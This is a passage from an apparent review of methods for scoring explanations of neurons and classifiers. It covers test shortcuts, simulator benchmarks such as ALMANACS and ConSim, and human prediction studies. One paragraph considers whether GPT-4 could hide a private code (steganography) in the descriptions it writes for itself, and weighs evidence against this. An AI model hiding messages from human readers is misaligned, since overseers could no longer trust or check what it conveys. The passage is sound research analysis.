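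The active texts are 17 tokens long, and the program that prepares them centers each one on its strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token in 91.3 percent of them. The program then marks every token whose activation is at least 30 percent of the peak, so it nearly always marks the center token. In the inactive texts, the program places marks at random, but it restarts its random-number generator from the same point each time, so the marks keep falling in the same places and almost never on the center.

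Answering yes whenever the center token is marked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models that were given the descriptions and texts.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the program's code and infer which version of the code the site had used. The first rule's exact score depends on this reconstruction. If the marks in inactive texts were equally likely to fall anywhere, the center would be marked about a fifth of the time and the rule would score 0.880. Its lead over the language models would then no longer be statistically clear. A second rule uses only the number of marks, not their position, and scores 0.969. It works because inactive texts have 3.6 marks on average and active texts only 1.9. The program counts all active tokens when it decides how many marks to give an inactive text, but marks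 only the stronger ones in active texts.

Other test sets have different weaknesses. Neuronpedia's newer runs for Gemma-2-2B use 127-token texts in which the peak can be anywhere, and the center rule scores only 0.552 on them. The rule that counts marks scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models, but this result covers only 27 runs. The current version of delphi, EleutherAI's software, marks one fixed position in every inactive text, and a rule that checks this position scores 0.978. SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, avoids the problem because its detection test has no marks.

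Chen also works out how to remove the cue. Let D be the largest difference, for any set of mark patterns, between how often those patterns occur in active and in inactive texts. Then no rule based only on the marks can do better than

BA = ½ (1 + D)

If the patterns are equally common in both groups, D is 0 and every such rule performs at chance. A program could make the patterns equally common by copying the marks from a randomly chosen active text onto each inactive one. Chen derived this method but did not build a test set with it.

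### Differences between texts and within them

The simulation score also has a shortcut. OpenAI's published files list each neuron's five top-activating texts first. Chen tested a rule that predicts 1 for every token in those five texts and 0 for every token in the rest. Across 400 neurons, the rule's average correlation with the true activations was 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. Chen thought of the rule after seeing the data. GPT-4 can't have used it, because it wasn't given the order of the texts. The comparison shows how well a predictor can score without any information about individual tokens.

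For example, suppose the true activations in two two-token texts are 6 and 2 in the first and 0 and 0 in the second. A simulator that predicts 1 for both tokens in the first and 0 for both in the second gets a correlation of 0.82. Its predictions show which text activates the unit, but not which of that text's tokens activates it more strongly.

Chen splits the correlation into a part for differences within texts and a part for differences between them:

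r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation after subtracting each text's average, so it measures how well the simulator ranks tokens within a text. r_b is the correlation between the texts' average predicted and average true activations, weighted by text length. η² is the share of variation in the true activations that lies between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. If a simulator makes the same prediction for every token in a text, η̂ is 1 and the r_w term is zero, so its score is r_b η. Its highest possible score is η, which it reaches when it predicts every text's average exactly. In the example, 16 of the 24 units of squared variation lie between the texts, so η = √(16/24) ≈ 0.82.

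For OpenAI's neurons, η is 0.288 on average. Someone who knew only each text's average activation would therefore outscore both GPT-4 and Jev, the commercial model that reached 0.197 with the same descriptions. Jev leads GPT-4 by 0.037, mostly because it was better at predicting which texts would be active. About 0.027 of that lead comes from differences between texts and only 0.010 from differences within them.

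### Do the shortcuts affect the results?

Scorers may not use a shortcut even when the test items contain one. Chen looked at the few fuzzing items on which the center rule gives the wrong answer. Three language models each accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 active texts whose center token was unmarked, and rejected all five inactive texts whose center token was marked. The models evidently weren't just following the center mark, although 16 items per model are too few to rule out a weaker influence. They may still have used the number of marks, since they tended to do better on features where the counting rule also did better.

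Chen then built a cleaner simulation test for 49 features, using 64-token stretches of ordinary web text with the peak activation at a random position. Jev scored 0.331 with the true descriptions and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among the features. Predicting the peak at the same position for every feature scored 0.015, even with the best position chosen after the fact. Differences within texts accounted for 0.285 of Jev's 0.331. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the open model, scored 0.194 with the true descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. These results are good evidence that a description can help a model predict activations on individual tokens.

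The scores were still lower than on Neuronpedia's centered texts, where Jev averaged 0.478 on the same features. The length of the texts and the mix of active and inactive ones also changed, and these changes may explain some of the difference.

Lower scores matter less if they leave the features in the same order. In a test planned in advance, Chen found a rank correlation of 0.73 between Jev's scores on the two sets of texts. Jev's scores on the centered texts had a lower correlation, 0.51, with the scores of a rule that always predicts the center. The study therefore did not show that the position cue reorders features, but it didn't rule this out either, because it covered only one scorer and 49 features of one SAE. On artificial scores, the same test reliably detected the cue only once the cue made up about 70 percent of the mix.

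Other choices of text may change the order more. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* rescored about 250 features from each of two models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. It measured stability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means each feature keeps its score, and a value near 0 means the scores give almost no stable information about individual features. In each cell, the first number is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B.

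| What changed | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.16 |
| Random draw of texts | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.02 / −0.05 |
| Explainer | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.57 / 0.44 |
| Wording of the description | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.86 / 0.93 |

Detection scores were the most stable overall, but even they changed a great deal with a new draw of texts. Fuzzing scores changed when only the wording of the description changed. These changes were not visible in the averages. Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on four collections of text, yet the ten best features on one random draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. SAE design accounted for at most 11 percent of the variation, so a small difference between two SAEs scored on different texts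 means very little.

These figures might have been better with larger collections. Each collection had only 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens, while Paulo and colleagues collected activations over ten million. Rare features would have been active in few of the texts. In Chen's data, comparing two halves of each set suggested that noise alone would still have allowed a rank correlation of about 0.9. A feature's scores on Wikipedia and on computer code may also rightly differ if it responds to different things in each, though this is less likely to explain differences between two collections of general web text.

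### Which controls would have caught the faults

Hase and Bansal's tests with people had four controls: new inputs, a baseline without explanations, balanced test items, and a prediction on every item. Testing only on new inputs would have prevented another fault that Chen found in delphi. For every feature, the explainer has already seen 10 of the 50 active test texts, so a description fitted closely to those texts gets an unfair advantage.

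Balancing how often the described word appears in active and inactive texts would have exposed the problem with the broad description of the "stop" feature. If all 50 inactive texts contained "stop", as the 50 active ones do, that description would score 0.5. Hase and Bansal did the equivalent when they balanced cases where the model was right and wrong. Detection often uses equal numbers of active and inactive texts, which balances the yes and no answers but not how often the word appears in each group.

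The baseline would have detected the marks only if the person or model making the predictions had first seen examples with their answers, as Hase and Bansal's participants had. Someone who saw a few fuzzing items with their answers might well notice that the center token is marked whenever the answer is yes. A language model given only an empty or shuffled description sees no such examples, so it can score at chance even when the items reveal the answers. Chen trained a small model to predict activations from Neuronpedia's texts. With descriptions, it scored 0.526 on new features. The same kind of model trained without descriptions scored 0.438, or 83 percent as much. On the cleaner web texts, the version with descriptions fell to 0.193.

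Shuffled descriptions are closer to the control that Colin and colleagues used, in which heatmaps ignored the classifier. Both controls keep the form of the explanation but remove its connection to the model. They show whether a particular reader benefits from the explanation's content, while a trained baseline or a simple rule shows how well anyone could score without that content.

The fourth control makes no difference here, because the automated tests already require an answer for every text. None of the four deals well with the order of OpenAI's files, which neither a person nor a simulator would see. Researchers can address this by reporting the correlation within texts separately, as Chen recommends.

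## Whether a language model uses the explanation it is given

When Paulo and colleagues gave their scorers random descriptions, accuracy fell to chance, so the scorers' answers must have depended on the descriptions. By contrast, a language model that predicts another model's output can often guess it without any explanation, because its training data included many film reviews and moral dilemmas.

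### Questions without a right answer

Mills and colleagues designed their benchmark, ALMANACS, so that general knowledge would help as little as possible. Every item is a yes-or-no question with no objectively correct answer. In one, a doctor at a small hospital can save either a group of patients or a single patient. The question comes from a template with five gaps, each with 15 possible phrases, such as "orphans needing emergency surgeries" for the group. There are 15 templates for each of 12 topics, which include hiring decisions, sycophancy and power seeking. GPT-4 drafted several hundred templates per topic, and the researchers kept those on which logistic regression, a simple statistical method, predicted worst.

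The models to be explained were Flan-Alpaca and Vicuna, two small open language models. For each template, Mills and colleagues recorded the probability that a model would answer "yes" to each of 500 training questions and 50 test questions. The training questions use only some of the phrases, so the test questions contain phrases not covered by the answers given to a simulator.

The simulator, GPT-4, saw the ten training questions most similar to each test question, each with the model's answer and an explanation, and then estimated the probability of "yes". It got no explanation for the test question, which rules out the label leakage that Hase and colleagues had to adjust for. In the baseline, GPT-4 saw the same ten questions and answers without the explanations.

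The study compared four kinds of explanation. A counterfactual was a similar question to which the model had given a clearly different answer. A rationalization was the model's own account of its reasons. The other two were lists of the 25 most important tokens, chosen by attention (how much weight the model's last layer put on each token) or by integrated gradients.

If the model's probability of "yes" is y and GPT-4's estimate is ŷ, the main error measure is

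error = y · ln(y / ŷ) + (1 − y) · ln((1 − y) / (1 − ŷ))

A perfect estimate has an error of 0. An estimate of 0.6 when the true value is 0.8 has an error of about 0.09, which is close to GPT-4's average error.

| Method of prediction | Error for Flan-Alpaca | Error for Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the training answers | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 without explanations | 0.10 | 0.08 |
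| GPT-4 with counterfactuals | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with rationalizations | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 with attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

None of the explanations reliably beat the baseline, but results for single topics varied more. Counterfactuals reduced the error for Flan-Alpaca on sycophancy questions from 0.19 to 0.15, while Vicuna's rationalizations increased the error on situational awareness questions from 0.12 to 0.27.

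Some of the explanations contained little useful information. One token list begins "post yes pon ? would choose to", which doesn't show how the details of the scenario matter. One of Flan-Alpaca's rationalizations justifies its answer as "a reasonable and reasonable decision". Mills and colleagues also print three examples of GPT-4's reasoning, none of which mentions the explanations. In these examples, GPT-4 looks for patterns in the ten answers, such as higher probabilities when a family's need is more urgent. Three examples can't show how often this happens, but they are consistent with the average results.

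### A check with a known rule

The result could also mean that GPT-4 is unable to apply explanations. To check this, Mills and colleagues replaced the language model with a formula. It gives each of the five phrases in a question a score s, multiplies each score by a weight w, and turns the sum into a probability:

P(yes) = σ(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ + w₅s₅)

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The researchers then wrote two explanations of the formula. The exact one gave the weights and the scores of all the phrases in the training questions. The vague one ranked the five gaps by influence and named the most extreme phrases for each, such as "seventy people", which pushes the answer toward no, and "five people", which pushes it toward yes.

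Without an explanation, GPT-4's average error was 0.54, higher than the 0.41 error from always predicting the average training answer. The vague explanation reduced GPT-4's error to 0.30, and the exact one reduced it to 0.16. GPT-4 can therefore use an explanation that states a general rule, even a rough one.

Some of the remaining error comes from GPT-4's arithmetic. In one example with the exact weights, GPT-4 calculated a sum of −1.24, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.22. It then dropped the minus sign and answered 0.775. The same explanation would have received a better score with a simulator that was better at arithmetic.

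The check is also easier than the benchmark. Mills and colleagues wrote these explanations to be useful, and each one covers the whole template. In the main test, GPT-4 had to work out a general pattern from comments on ten separate answers. GPT-4 may be able to follow a stated rule but still miss a useful hint in a rationalization.

### The same test with people

Ten paid labelers then made predictions for 40 hours each, at a cost of $320 per person. They worked through 1,848 prompts from five of the topics and saw the same ten examples as GPT-4. To qualify, they had to answer three easy questions whose explanations clearly pointed to the answer.

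Averaged over the five topics, no kind of explanation clearly helped people either. Mills and colleagues count this as support for using GPT-4, but the support is fairly weak, since both tests may have been too noisy to show an effect. The results differed in one informative case, hiring decisions, where rationalizations and token lists helped people but GPT-4 did equally well with and without them.

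GPT-4 was more accurate than the labelers on almost every topic and with almost every kind of explanation. Mills and colleagues suspect that it learns more than people do from ten answers without explanations. If so, explanations help GPT-4 less than they help people, and ALMANACS is more likely to miss a real benefit to people than to show a false one.

### ConSim and its hidden class names

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of text classifiers. One of the classifiers predicts a person's occupation from a short biography. The explanations consist of "concepts", patterns in the classifier's internal activity, each described by a few words. SAE features are one kind of concept, and several older mathematical methods produce others.

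The test has three phases:

1. In the initial phase, the simulator reads a description of the task. It may also get a general explanation that lists the most important concepts for each class.
2. In the learning phase, it sees 20 texts with the classifier's outputs. It may also see which concepts contributed to each output.
3. In the evaluation phase, it predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts, without explanations of them.

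Some prompts leave out the 20 examples, and baseline prompts leave out the explanations. The classifier is wrong on half of the 40 texts, much as in Hase and Bansal's test with people.

In one published prompt, such an explanation links the class "dentist" to a concept with the words "dentistry", "dental" and "teeth", as anyone would expect. It also links "dentist" to a concept with the words "patel", "bangalore", "delhi", "nagar" and "india". Without the explanation, a simulator could not predict from general knowledge of dentistry that this classifier associates Indian names and places with dentists.

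With the real class names, though, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini did about as well without explanations as with them. Poché and colleagues suspected that it was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the concepts. They also ran the test with anonymous names, replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0", for example, so that a simulator had to work out what each class meant from the examples and explanations. With these names, explanations clearly improved its predictions.

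The researchers ranked the methods by counting how often each scored higher than another across the experimental settings. Non-negative matrix factorization, which breaks activity into parts that add together without cancelling out, came first. SAEs and independent component analysis tied for second. Principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, which find the few directions that capture the most variation, ranked below the baseline that used no explanations. Two Gemini models from Google produced similar rankings.

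The GPT-4o-mini experiments used more than 23,000 prompts and cost about $7. Poché and colleagues acknowledged they had no proof that people would rank the methods the same way.

### High scores from class names alone

In September 2026, a team with the same lead author, Poché, published a replication. They used Qwen-3.5-9B, an open model, as the main simulator and repeated the central comparisons with three others. Besides concepts, they tested lists of important words from LIME and reasons written by a language model.

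The concept methods ranked in broadly the same order as before. But with real class names, concepts generally improved accuracy by only one to three percentage points for three of the four simulators. Written reasons did not reliably improve accuracy for any simulator. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the four, mostly did worse with explanations than without.

In one condition, the prompt contained only a task description and the class names. Without examples, outputs or explanations, the simulators had no information about how this particular classifier behaves, but on several datasets they still predicted more than 70 percent of its outputs correctly.

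Giving the correct label every time would score only 50 percent, because the classifier is wrong on half of the test texts. Let c be the share of the classifier's correct outputs that the simulator matches, and w the share of its errors that the simulator matches. Then

score = ½ (c + w)

For a score of 0.7, c + w must be 1.4. Since c can't be more than 1, w must be at least 0.4. On 20 texts, the simulator needs 14 matches. At most ten can come from texts the classifier got right, so at least four must come from texts where the simulator made the same error as the classifier.

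A likely reason is that the same texts mislead both models. If a physician's biography mentions several operations, the classifier may answer "surgeon", and so may a simulator that has never seen the classifier's outputs. Including many errors in the test therefore only partly prevents a simulator from scoring well through prior knowledge.

On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, the simulators' errors did not overlap with the classifier's in this way. With only the class names, every simulator gave the correct label more than 90 percent of the time. The simulators agreed with the classifier 45 to 53 percent of the time, whichever explanations they had. Agreement could have risen a lot, but the simulators kept labelling the reviews from their content instead of using the explanations to predict the classifier's labels. The classifier's mistakes may also have been impossible to predict from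 any list of words.

Other results also suggest that the explanations had little influence:

- Depending on which two prompts are compared, 77 to 90 percent of the predictions were the same.
- For one set of medical occupations, singular value decomposition explained "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", which it marked as counting against the class. An SAE gave "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods had an average score of 0.712.
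- An explicit instruction to reproduce the classifier's output "even when you would otherwise disagree" generally lowered the scores.

Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Without explanations, the simulators did worse on these emotions, so they had more room to improve.

### What hiding the names rewards

The replication also found a problem with anonymous class names. Poché and colleagues invented an explanation in which each concept is just the name of a class. For the output "surgeon", it gives the concept "surgeon" and reveals nothing else about the classifier. With real class names, its average score was only 0.002 above the baseline, as one would hope.

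When the class names were anonymous, telling the simulator what they stood for beat every real explanation method. The average score was 0.138 above the baseline and 0.022 above the SAE's, because a simulator that knew Class_0 meant "surgeon" could classify the texts itself. The SAE's lead of about 0.116 over the baseline may have the same cause, since words like "surgery" and "surgical" reveal the class almost as well as its name does. Removing the class names from the explanations would therefore not be enough to prevent this.

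Here the explanation reveals what the labels mean, which helps with every item, so testing on new texts doesn't prevent the leak. In Hase and colleagues' test, an explanation could give away the answer to a single item.

Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the classifier's errors and adding a baseline that only leaks the labels. They also recommend using several simulators, preferably capable ones, and reporting each one's results separately. Researchers should run enough repetitions and report effect sizes as well as statistical significance. The tasks should be new or difficult enough that a simulator can't solve them from prior knowledge.

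The researchers caution that their observations "do not establish that explanations are unused". The explanations may have contained little that was new to the simulators, or the simulators may have ignored useful content. A planted rule, like the formula in ALMANACS, would help distinguish between these possibilities. The simulators also had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models may behave differently.

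### Explanations that do change predictions

Mayne and colleagues also used a baseline, and found that explanations helped. They had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. A panel of five models, some of them among the 18, then predicted the explaining model's answers for real cases that differed from the explained one in at most two features. Explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11 to 37 percent of the possible improvement.

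The task was more favorable to explanations than ALMANACS was. Most of the explained models were far more capable than Flan-Alpaca and Vicuna, and each explanation concerned a case very similar to the test case. The benefit also varied by subject, from 6 percent of the possible improvement on moral dilemmas to 43 percent on diabetes.

These simulators clearly used the explanations, but most of what they used was not specific to the model being explained. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations achieved 30 to 36 percent of the possible improvement, and the replacements achieved 28 to 33 percent. About nine-tenths of the benefit could therefore come from a model that had no information about the explained model's inner workings. The remaining difference was small but consistent across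 all five families, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. The replacements may have worked so well because different models weigh symptoms in similar ways, in which case the replacements could also be accurate explanations of the original model.

Hong and Roth found that, without explanations, predictions tended to repeat the model's original answer. Explanations reduced this tendency, especially when the original answer was wrong, which may account for part of their benefit.

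An explanation can also influence a simulator without making it more accurate overall. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected surprising behavior from real conversations and tested what caused it. For example, Google's open model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The simulator, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and judged whether a proposed change like this one would affect the behavior.

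Some versions of the simulator also had access to information about the model's internal activity. One could request descriptions of the 15 most active SAE features at up to 32 tokens at a time. The others used two newer tools that describe internal activity in words. None was more accurate than the simulator given only the conversation. The overall result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and an overnight search for better prompts and settings didn't change it.

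The tools' outputs changed the simulator's answers, sometimes for the better, but other outputs missed the relevant information or misled the simulator. A gain of zero can therefore hide many changed predictions, so it helps to report how often an explanation corrected a prediction and how often it made one wrong. The outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behavior, but almost never stated that one caused the other. For one of the newer tools, such a statement appeared for only 0.6 percent of the prompt changes that affected the behavior.

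### What carries over to neuron descriptions

Prior knowledge is much less useful for predicting a neuron's activations than for predicting a classifier's outputs. A simulator that knows a classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative can guess many of its outputs, but one that knows only that a neuron is in layer 10 of GPT-2 can infer almost nothing about which words activate it. Chen's finding that shuffled descriptions score close to zero supports this. The high scores from class names alone are therefore not a reason to think that simulators ignore neuron descriptions.

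*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* illustrates the difference.

This 2025 paper examines methods in which one language model describes another's internal activity in words. On some of the usual tests, the describing model could answer just as well from the original text, without access to the activity, because those tests cover things the text itself reveals. But the text alone does not reveal which of its words activate a given neuron.

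A neuron without a description is more like one of ConSim's anonymous classes, a number whose meaning the simulator has to learn. In ConSim, revealing that meaning counts as a leak because researchers already know that the classifier can output "surgeon". With a neuron, researchers are trying to find out the meaning, so a description is supposed to supply it.

General knowledge does help the simulator apply a description. The description 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals' doesn't list the capitals, so the simulator has to supply the fact that Austin is one. The simulator can fill in hundreds of examples when the topic is familiar, but an equally accurate description of an unfamiliar pattern has to list them. Simulation scores therefore probably favor units that match categories the simulator already has.

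## Whether people can predict from the same descriptions

A description can help a simulator predict a neuron's activations without helping a person do so. Suppose a neuron is accurately described as responding to the names of minor-league baseball pitchers. GPT-4 was trained on many baseball reports and might predict the activations fairly well, but most people wouldn't recognize the names.

Researchers who say that people have validated their scores may mean that people prefer the higher-scoring descriptions, that people agree with the simulator about which descriptions are good or about single items, or that people can predict a unit's activity from its description, which is what the simulation score measures for a model. Preference and agreement are easier to test, but neither guarantees prediction. Anyone who sees "terrier" and "spaniel" highlighted will prefer the description "dogs"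 to "function words", but may still guess wrong about whether the unit responds to "wolf". Agreement between people and simulators can also be weak. When Hase and colleagues took the place of their T5 simulator, their results on single items matched T5's only weakly, and the labelers in ALMANACS benefited from explanations of hiring decisions that made no difference to GPT-4.

### OpenAI's checks with contractors

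GPT-4 both wrote and read OpenAI's descriptions, so their wording might have carried hints that people miss. Atkinson and Feucht call this worry steganography, the hiding of a message in an innocent-looking text. Lazaridou and colleagues saw something similar in 2020, when "Mike has a hat" came to convey more between their two models than it did to human readers. Those models had trained together, though, while OpenAI only gave GPT-4 instructions, so little in that setup would have led it to develop a private code. Selection adds some pressure toward one, because Arora and colleagues used the best-scoring of 20 candidate descriptions for each neuron, and a phrase that happened to suit the simulator was more likely to be kept.

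OpenAI hired contractors to write and evaluate descriptions, and the contractors preferred the ones that scored higher. This preference is reasonable evidence against a private code, because a coded description would probably look wrong or empty to a person. But it is weak evidence that people can predict activations, because Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings of an explanation did not indicate how much it helped.

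OpenAI found that GPT-4's descriptions were worse on average than people's. This is stronger evidence against a code, because GPT-4 should have had an advantage in reading its own hints. But an average can hide exceptions, and another method produced the opposite result. Atkinson and Feucht describe SASC, in which a language model writes new texts to fit a description and a program measures how strongly the unit responds to them. For parts of BERT, an older language model, SASC's descriptions scored higher than human ones.

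Even the largest simulators still did worse than people in human evaluation, so GPT-4 was probably not getting much out of the descriptions that people missed. Because this comparison relied on human evaluation, it is better evidence about agreement than about how accurately people could predict each token's activation.

### Ratings given next to the activations

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* allows a closer comparison of preferences and simulation scores. It tested five ways of showing a neuron's activations to the explainer. Five authors then rated the resulting descriptions from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced each one. They didn't use crowdworkers because they thought the task needed too much expertise. Each author rated one neuron from each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, for a total of 240 evaluations per explainer.

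With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, a prompt that showed each text followed by a list of its most active tokens got the highest average rating, 4.31. OpenAI's original prompt, which puts a number after every token, got the lowest, 3.49. Ranking the five prompts by simulation score gave the same order, except that third and fourth place were swapped. The top prompt scored 0.212 and the bottom one 0.172. With GPT-4 as the explainer, neither the ratings nor the simulation scores differed clearly between prompts.

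Raters gave GPT-4's descriptions an average of 4.3 to 4.4 out of 5, but the descriptions' simulation scores were only about 0.22 for neurons selected in the same way. Part of the gap may come from the simulator, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, which was weaker than GPT-4. The raters also had an easier task, because they could see the neuron's activations and only had to judge whether the description fitted them.

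*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies a stricter standard, treating each description as a claim that the neuron activates on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. By this standard, even GPT-4's top-rated descriptions had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. The neuron was inactive on about a third of the texts that fitted its description, and half of the texts that activated it did not fit the description. A person who applied the description literally to predict activations would make the same mistakes.

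### Choosing the more activating image

Researchers studying image models had people predict the activity of single units several years before OpenAI's paper. Borowski and colleagues introduced the task in 2020. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran it on a large scale with nine models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023).

A participant sees nine images that activate a unit very strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. Two new images appear between them, and the participant picks the one that activates the unit more. In the standard version, the new images are also among the most and least activating in a large collection. After passing practice trials, participants completed 40 trials with feedback, mixed with five obvious ones to catch people who weren't paying attention. The study collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900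 people on 767 units, about 30 people per unit.

People chose correctly about 80 percent of the time when the reference images were real photographs. Guessing would give 50 percent, and someone who knew the answer on 60 percent of trials and guessed on the rest would score 80 percent. Synthetic reference images, which a program generates to activate the unit as strongly as possible, helped less. Newer and larger models were no easier to predict than GoogLeNet, a model from almost a decade earlier.

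This tests prediction, but the explanations are pictures. It shows that many units follow a pattern that people can recognize and apply, not that anyone has put the pattern into words. The standard version also uses only extreme activations, and Zimmermann and colleagues report that accuracy drops sharply when the two images produce less extreme ones. The simulation score has the same weakness when it is computed on top-activating texts.

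### Image models in place of people

The human responses gave researchers something that the OpenAI procedure lacked, a large public record against which to check a substitute for people. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, built a very simple one. It uses LPIPS, a measure that compares two images by the activity they produce in an already trained network. For each of the two new images x, the program finds the most similar of the nine strongly activating images x₁ to x₉:

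s(x) = max sim(x, xₖ), for k from 1 to 9

It then picks the image with the higher s. Running the task with people had cost about $12,000, and the program needs nobody.

Klindt and colleagues tested a substitute for human judges by comparing its choices with those people had made for a network called ResNet50. In the early layers, agreement reached an AUROC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. People don't always agree with each other, so even a perfect substitute could not reach 1. Agreement was weaker in later layers, probably because units there respond to things like animals and vehicles, and two photographs of dogs can look very different.

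The program's accuracy on the task was often close to 100 percent, which made it hard to tell good units from better ones. Klindt and colleagues therefore switched to a measure that involves no prediction, the average similarity among a unit's five most activating images. With it they found directions, or combinations of neurons, whose top images look more alike than those of single neurons. They searched mostly in an early layer, where the program had agreed best with people, but the network had been trained on a different set of images. The human data also covered only single neurons, so the claim that the new directions are easier for people to understand rests on this substitute for human tests. More recently, *AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) proposes automated versions of these experiments as a benchmark.

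An older experiment gives a reason for caution. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019) compared three methods that score each pixel of an image by its importance to the output of a model that classified faces as angry or happy. The researchers showed 62 online participants only the highest-scoring pixels of each face, gradually increasing the share from 5 to 60 percent, and asked them to name the emotion.

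Ranked by participants' accuracy, the methods were clearly ordered, with guided backpropagation first, layerwise relevance propagation second, and the plain gradient last. Biessmann and Refiano then gave the same partly hidden faces to the model, as automated evaluations often do. The model's accuracy produced no consistent ranking, and the plain gradient sometimes came first.

The automated test here had the model classify damaged images, with no simulator reading an explanation. The model wasn't very accurate even on whole images. The human task also differs from a simulation test, because participants named the emotion they saw instead of predicting the model's output. With guided backpropagation, they tended to repeat the model's mistakes more often. Biessmann and Refiano count this against the method, which is reasonable if the goal is the right answer, but in a simulation test, matching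 the model's mistakes would have raised participants' scores.

### Crowd workers and the full range of activations

Earlier crowd studies of neuron descriptions mostly showed people the top-activating images and asked how well the description fitted. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out that this measures only recall, so it does not penalize descriptions that are too broad. In the final version, *Beyond Top Activations*, people apply the description to images from across the neuron's whole activation range.

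A crowdworker sees a description and 15 images, and selects the images that show the described concept. The score is the correlation between these yes-or-no labels and the neuron's true activations. This is close to a simulation score with human simulators. The workers don't need to know that a neuron is involved, because the researchers turn the labels into predictions.

Most concepts are rare, so a random sample of images may contain no examples. Labeling all 50,000 images would cost $600 for a single description, at three labels per image and 0.4 cents per label. The researchers instead use SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a text, to choose 180 images that are likely to affect the correlation. They correct for the uneven selection by weighting the images. An image that was ten times as likely to be picked as in a random sample gets a tenth of the weight.

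The other problem is that workers make mistakes, on about 23 percent of labels by the researchers' estimate. Suppose a concept appears in 100 of 10,000 images. A worker with that error rate would correctly mark 77 of the 100, but would also mark 2,277 of the other 9,900. Taking the majority of three workers reduces the error rate only to about 13 percent, which still leaves some 1,330 false labels. The study therefore estimates the probability that the concept is present, given the labels R:

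P(present | R) = P(R | present) · P(present) / [P(R | present) · P(present) + P(R | absent) · P(absent)]

If an image has a 5 percent chance of containing the concept before labeling, three yes labels out of three raise that chance to 66 percent, and two out of three raise it to 15 percent. A majority vote would count both cases as yes. One version of the analysis uses SigLIP's estimate for each image instead of 5 percent.

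The 2025 version of the study estimated the error rate at 13 percent, based on five neurons with clear concepts such as lizards. The later estimate was based on ten neurons. Error rates could be higher for vaguer descriptions.

With both techniques, the main study cost $2,160 and covered 100 neurons in each of two image models, with five descriptions per neuron. Linear Explanations, which ranked first, chooses a concept to fit all of a neuron's activations, not just the highest. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT also choose concepts from a fixed list. In MAIA and DnD, language models write the descriptions, and MAIA can test candidate descriptions by generating and editing images. The table gives each method's correlation, averaged over the two models.

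| Method | SigLIP alone | People alone | People and SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.269 | 0.114 | 0.213 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.188 | 0.098 | 0.146 |
| INVERT | 0.161 | 0.081 | 0.132 |
| MAIA | 0.145 | 0.072 | 0.113 |
| DnD | 0.129 | 0.085 | 0.104 |

("People alone" uses the 5 percent starting chance, although SigLIP still helped to choose the images.)

People and SigLIP agree on the top two methods. The combined column follows SigLIP's order, while people alone put DnD third and MAIA last, but the bottom three are too close for the human labels to separate with any confidence. Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect is statistically clear only when SigLIP's estimates are included. Those estimates could favor Linear Explanations, because it used SigLIP to choose its concepts.

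Random labeling mistakes pull a correlation toward zero, and the workers made many, so the low numbers in the human column don't show that people understand the descriptions less well than SigLIP does. On neurons with known labels, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as an evaluation with 800 human labels per description. Those neurons responded to ordinary categories of objects, which such a model recognizes well.

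According to Atkinson and Feucht, human judges preferred MAIA's descriptions of artificial neurons to those of MILAN, an older method, and slightly preferred them to human-written ones. MAIA also beats MILAN on SigLIP's correlations, so preference and prediction agree on that pair. But the judges did not compare MAIA with a single well-chosen concept from a list. *Beyond Top Activations* suggests that methods based on language models did poorly because they focus on the images that activate a neuron most, which makes their descriptions too specific.

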